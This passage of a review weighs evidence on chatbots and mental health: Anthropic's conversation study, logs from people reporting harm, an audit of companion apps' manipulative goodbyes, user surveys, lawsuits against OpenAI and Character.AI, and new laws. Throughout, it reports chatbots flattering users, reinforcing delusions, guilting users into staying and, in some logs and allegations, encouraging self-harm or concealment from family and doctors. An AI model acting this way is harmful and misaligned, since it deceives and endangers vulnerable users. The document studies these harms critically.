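Regret also doesn't show that the chatbot's message was worse than the one the user would have written. People regretted texting former partners before chatbots could draft the messages. To estimate what the drafts changed, researchers would need to follow similar people who wrote their own messages.

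The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had taken actions that showed signs of distortion. Those signs often included regret. Users seem to mark a conversation down once they recognise the harm, but many rate it before they have any consequences to report.

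This supports the worry about training chatbots on approval, though only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a more cautious reply. Anthropic's own reward model didn't show the same strong preference. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to invite disempowering answers and had Claude generate 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that the reward model scored highest didn't much change the share of disempowering ones. On these prompts, training with that model would have done little to worsen or fix the problem.

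Among the rated conversations, potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics.

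### Logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose relatives reported it. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers reviewed all the transcripts themselves, then had a version of Google's Gemini check 391,562 messages for 28 features.

The logs show how a delusion can develop. One person writing a screenplay had the chatbot play one of the characters and fell in love with it. Another came for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A third was discussing whether AI is sentient and offered contrary evidence from articles and acquaintances. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger.

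Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. When they averaged the rates for each participant, so that the longest logs didn't dominate, the figure was more than 70%. One person's log contains 31% of all the messages.

Both figures depend on a broad definition. The markers include restating what the user said, which therapists also do. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. In 37.5%, they said that the users or their ideas had great significance, which is harder to defend. Because the study has no comparison group, it can't show that these messages caused the delusions. Chatbots might restate and praise just as often in conversations with people who come to no harm.

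Conversation length is similarly hard to interpret. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who were already going to have long conversations may be more likely to turn romantic.

The chatbots' replies to people in crisis are worrying, whatever caused the crisis. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged the thoughts in a third of them, although the figure is 17% in one passage of the paper.

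We can't estimate from these logs how common delusions are among chatbot users. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so all 19 people showed such signs by design. The researchers also don't know how many people used the same chatbots without harm, or what share of the world's serious cases these 19 represent. GPT-4o appears in about 81% of the conversations where the researchers could identify the model, but without knowing how much everyone else used it, we can't tell whether it was riskier than other models.

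### From a rate to a number of people

Sharma and colleagues could estimate a rate because they started with a random sample of all Claude conversations. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Those conversations would involve 76,000 people a day if each person affected had one, or 19,000 if each had four.

The number depends even more on the classifier, which can miss real cases and raise false alarms:

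share flagged = (real cases × share caught) + (other conversations × false-alarm rate)

In the table, "real cases" and "other conversations" are shares of the total. The flagged share stays at 0.076%, and each person is assumed to have one conversation.

| If the classifier... | People affected per day |
|---|---|
| makes no mistakes | 76,000 |
| misses half the real cases but raises no false alarms | 152,000 |
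| catches every real case but wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 other conversations | 26,000 |
| catches every real case, but only 39% of its flags are correct | about 30,000 |
| wrongly flags 1 in 1,300 other conversations | about 0 |

The 39% comes from Moore and colleagues' classifier, which raised 49 flags when checked on 280 randomly chosen messages. Most of the human raters agreed with only 19 of those flags. Anthropic used a different model for a different task, so its classifier may be much more accurate. But even a careful team can evidently build a classifier whose flags on ordinary messages are mostly wrong.

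Anthropic's own check is too small to show which row is closest to the truth. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the classifier matched that person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is fairly good agreement, but a classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations would probably make no such mistake in a sample of 50.

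Rating errors of just one level can also substantially distort the severe rate. The sample contained about 1,140 conversations rated severe for beliefs and 6,060 rated moderate. If 600 of the severe ratings should have been moderate, the classifier would have overrated only about one in eleven of the moderate conversations, but the true severe rate would be less than half the published one. The initial filter also missed cases, discarding about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test.

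The most useful next step would be for people to read a few hundred flagged conversations, with the users' permission. Moore and colleagues did this for their most sensitive categories, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. Finding the cases a classifier misses is harder, because someone would have to read a great many unflagged conversations.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

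Researchers can avoid some of these problems by talking to the chatbots themselves. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) did this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* to find out what companion apps do when a user tries to leave.

In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and more than half of the longest did. A goodbye therefore gives an app a recognisable last chance to keep some of its most engaged users from leaving.

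The researchers then tested six popular apps, including Replika and Character.ai, with 1,200 farewells. In 37% of cases, the app responded with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others offered a reason to stay, such as a new selfie from the companion. Some companions acted as if they were physically holding the user back.

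GPT-4o wrote the user's side of these conversations, although the paper's abstract calls them real farewells. It exchanged four messages with each companion and then said goodbye. The apps' replies were genuine, but the apps might reply differently to someone who has used them for two years than to a new user. If real users of these apps say goodbye as often as people did in the three sets of conversations, and get the same replies, they would encounter one of these tactics in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

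De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion that responded to their goodbye in different ways. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People usually do little after saying goodbye, so a large multiple can still be a small amount of time. If someone would normally stay for five seconds, 14 times as long is 70 seconds.

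People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance at the reply, not enjoyment. Someone who types "I said I'm leaving!" counts as more engaged than someone who closes the app contentedly. This is an unusually clear case of engagement without benefit, because the user has just said she wants to leave.

The tactics may also drive users away. In the final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say that they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. A company that measures time spent in the app might keep these replies, but if people act on what they say, one that measures how many users return might drop them.

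The audit can't show whether the companies built these replies into their products deliberately. The companies have a motive, since most of the apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases. But a language model could also have learned clingy goodbyes from romantic fiction, or from training that rewarded longer conversations. Participants thought the tactics exposed companies to greater legal risk, and they reacted worst to companions that sounded needy or coercive.

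## Surveys, case reports and the laws that followed

Conversation records show what people have asked chatbots to do, but not what they would be willing to hand over, so researchers also run surveys. Users' own accounts and lawsuits describe rarer experiences, which a survey of a thousand people could easily miss.

### What people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking flights to coping with distress. Each person considered one randomly chosen task from each area and rated, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if the system could do the whole task.

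Travel scored highest, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest, at 1.51, and was also the area where people trusted AI least. There, 31.8% of answers were "none", compared with 10.4% for travel, and only 10% were for handing over the whole task.

The high score for communication may not apply to the woman's message to her friend, because the category covered translation, note-taking, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service as well as drafting messages. Someone who would gladly let an AI handle a customer service call may feel differently about an apology. Fewer than 60 people on average rated each task, too few to compare the tasks reliably.

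Trust was the strongest predictor of willingness to hand over choices. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.47 points more willingness. People were also more willing if they had already used AI for the task, expected to save money, or liked the idea of AI taking the lead in a team with a person. They were less willing if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the researchers adjusted for the other answers.

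Lower trust explains only part of the reluctance over emotional support. Average trust was 0.83 points lower for emotional support than for travel, which would reduce willingness by about 0.39 points, less than half of the 0.89-point gap in willingness. The question may explain some of the rest. One of the tasks was keeping a journal to process emotions, which would not serve its purpose if an AI did all of it.

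The participants were judging imagined agents. About 62% had a positive attitude towards AI, and more than half used chatbots at least daily, so a more typical sample might be warier.

### What people report doing

Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* repeats a finding that more than a quarter of American adults, including nearly 40% of those under 50, turn to chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. The figures match those in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from May 2026. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, report that 27% of 4,031 adult internet users met its definition of a "companion user". The share was 36% at ages 18 to 29 and 38% at ages 30 to 49.

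A person met that definition if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including entertainment. The last column of the table shows each share multiplied by 27%.

| Purpose | Share of companion users | Share of internet-using adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertaining themselves | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
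| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Roleplaying situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

About one in ten adults online had therefore asked AI for personal advice, and one in twenty had used it for company when lonely. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports similar figures from a different survey, in which 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, the figures were 20% and 7%.

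The newest large survey of children is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which questioned 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. About 32% of the children, or 37% of those who used AI, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of those who had done so sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Teens Use and View AI*. Of the 1,458 teenagers they surveyed in autumn 2025, 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The wording of the question probably explains some of the gap, since a teenager who complains to ChatGPT about his maths teacher has discussed a problem but might not call it emotional support.

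Children who used AI more were also lonelier. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media says lonely children may be turning to AI for support, or relying on AI may be displacing healthier ways of coping. Most teenagers still seem to prefer talking to people. In a 2025 survey covered by Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), 67% found conversations with AI less satisfying than those with humans.

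### How reluctance and use fit together

People can be reluctant to hand over their emotional lives and still confide in a chatbot. In about 68% of the answers on emotional tasks in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents wanted AI to do at least a little. Among people who wanted some help with distress or coping and described what they had in mind, at least 90% asked for the AI to assist or work alongside them. One wanted "a sounding board". Complaining to a chatbot about a friend hands over much less than the survey's question described.

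The two kinds of survey also describe different people. If one adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, most adults can be reluctant to confide in a chatbot while millions do. The choice also depends on circumstances. Someone answering a questionnaire in the afternoon can imagine phoning her sister, but at two in the morning only the chatbot may be available.

Some people also use chatbots they have doubts about. In Elon University's survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes wanted to keep them talking. A fifth had asked AI whether their use of it was healthy or dependent, but the answer is hard to trust if the chatbot tends to flatter them.

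### When a companion changes

Some users discover how attached they are when a company changes its product. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay from its chatbots. People who had treated their Replika as a partner found it suddenly cold, and some described the change as a bereavement. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month.

Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI called the new model "less effusively agreeable". First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* reports that the change dismayed fans of GPT-4o, such as members of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, which had 48,000 members. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, then removed it from the consumer app in February 2026.

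This grief is good evidence of attachment but poor evidence of whether the chatbot benefited anyone, because people also grieve when they leave bad relationships. It also doesn't show how common strong attachment is. When Elon University (2026) asked companion users to imagine losing their personal conversations with AI, 24% expected to miss them a lot and 36% not at all.

The protests also complicate reflective endorsement. Many of GPT-4o's admirers knew about its reputation for flattery and still wanted it back. This may have been an informed choice, or months of flattery may have changed what they valued in a companion. To find out, researchers would have to follow them for some time after the withdrawal and ask again.

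### Testimony of benefit and Turkle's interviews

Among companion users in Elon University's survey, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, while 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. One respondent, isolated by poor health, relied on AI for social contact. Another pretended to be cheerful so that friends and family wouldn't worry, and told only the chatbot how depressed they were. That person may have found real relief, but the relief could also make it easier to keep hiding the depression from people who might help.

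Julian De Freitas, whose experiments found that chatbots relieve loneliness, told the Harvard Gazette that the loneliest people benefit most, but that the relief is temporary, so people start the next day no less lonely. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, answered that this pattern "suggests addictive technology". Temporary relief isn't enough to show addiction, since food also relieves hunger only temporarily. Better evidence would be people needing longer and longer conversations for the same relief, or giving up other company to have them.

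Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, is more pessimistic in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). An AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie describes interviews with parents whose children were convinced a person was inside the computer or phone. Turkle argues that people who form a connection with a machine start to think it is alive and loves them. MIT's announcement of the book adds that adults who use chatbots heavily "don't fare much better" than children.

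Interviews like these can reveal a confusion that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire. They can't show how many children share it, because worried parents have more reason to talk to a researcher. Among adults, the Elon survey partly supports Turkle, since 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being. But many others called it just a tool, and one wrote that AI doesn't care about them but is good at making them feel as if it does. Evidently, adults can become attached to an AI without being deceived about what it is.

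### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They brought seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports the Raines' allegation that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and within months was spending nearly four hours a day on it. They allege that GPT-4o presented itself as the only one who understood him, urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family, and encouraged and helped him to act on them. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI blocks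 requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing described by ThePrint, the company says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

Both sides' counts could be correct. The Raines say in their complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but a mention might be encouragement or a crisis line number. OpenAI's count of referrals leaves out what the chatbot said between them. OpenAI has separately acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In doing so, it conceded a weakness of the kind the Raines describe, but not that the weakness caused Adam's death.

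Many more suits followed, including seven against OpenAI on one day in November 2025. Four were over suicides, and three came from people who said that ChatGPT had provoked mental health crises. Other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports allegations that ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy and confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him.

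Three suits from October 2026 show how varied the alleged harms have become. In separate suits described in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that he asked ChatGPT about Stoicism and that it led him towards nihilism over the three months before his suicide. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says that police found no history of mental illness and considered these conversations a contributing factor, though no court has tested this account.

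A fourth October case concerns medical advice more than companionship. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, say that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication and advised her not to tell her doctor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it has discontinued the model, but its reply doesn't address whether the model's advice led to her death.

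### What the courts have decided

None of the reported rulings in these cases decides whether a chatbot caused a death or an illness. The San Francisco court now handles the Raine case together with similar ones. Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the families, gives the number of the joint proceeding as 5431. In April 2026, a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state court suit by his mother's estate. The judge was deciding only whether the two suits overlapped too much. In October, IBTimes UK still described the claims in the Wan case as unproven and contested.

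In May 2025, a Florida judge let a product liability claim against Character.AI proceed, despite the company's argument that free speech protected its chatbot. Character.AI and Google, a major backer, settled five families' cases in January 2026. First Things takes the settlement as a sign that the companies feared losing. They may have, but companies also settle to avoid publicity and legal costs, and a settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the alleged harm.

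Even a verdict against OpenAI wouldn't show how often chatbots cause such harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that each week 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07%, or 560,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of these people would presumably have had these problems without ChatGPT. If ten in every 100,000 users died by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, that would be 80,000 deaths, and some of those people would have had long conversations with it about their despair.

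This is a reason not to infer a rate from the lawsuits, but it doesn't refute any particular family's claim. A court can examine whether a chatbot isolated one boy or encouraged him, whatever happened to other users. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would need to compare similar people in crisis who talked to different chatbots, or to none.

### What the laws require

Legislators acted before any of these cases reached a verdict. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025.

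| Law | Main requirements | Harm it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Remind users at the start, and every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they aren't talking to a human; detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | People lose sight of what they are talking to; chatbots fail people in crisis |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled; maintain and publish a suicide-prevention protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; keep sexually explicit images from them | The same, plus overuse and sexual content among minors |
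| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Don't use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm | People make damaging decisions that they wouldn't otherwise have made |

No study seems to have shown yet that any of these laws reduces the harm it targets, and the evidence on similar measures is mixed at best. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human might help children like those Turkle interviewed. They are less likely to help adults who already know this, and an AI label did little to reduce the effect of flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

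The three-hour interval between reminders is also long. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Some of the people at greatest risk would see the reminder, but someone who spends four hours a day in twenty short conversations might never see it.

Moore and colleagues found that chatbots often neither discouraged self-harm nor pointed users to help, a failure that crisis referrals address. But Adam Raine received more than 100 referrals, if OpenAI's count is right. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they make each year. That count would not distinguish a chatbot that gave someone a helpline number and then kept encouraging their despair from one that persuaded them to call.

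The EU's ban comes closest to addressing the concerns about manipulation, but its requirement of significant harm is hard to meet. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye may well be manipulative, but a few more minutes of chat is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have to show that the tactic led, or was likely to lead, to something worse. Article 5 also doesn't name loneliness among the vulnerabilities that companies mustn't exploit, although a lawyer could argue that it counts as a social situation, which the article does cover.

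Courts have gone further with social media than with chatbots. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her case depended on the premise that features designed to hold attention can cause compulsive use and harm mental health. Allcott and colleagues found a small average benefit from leaving Facebook or Instagram. This is compatible with the verdict because the jury was judging harm to one person, and a product can seriously harm a few people while barely affecting most.

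A verdict of this kind gives companies a reason to change their designs but doesn't specify which changes would help. The companion laws in New York and California require reminders and referrals but do little to restrict flattery, so a chatbot could comply with both and still tell every user that she was right about her friend. Researchers could test these requirements by comparing users in the two states with similar users elsewhere, unless companies make the same changes for everyone.
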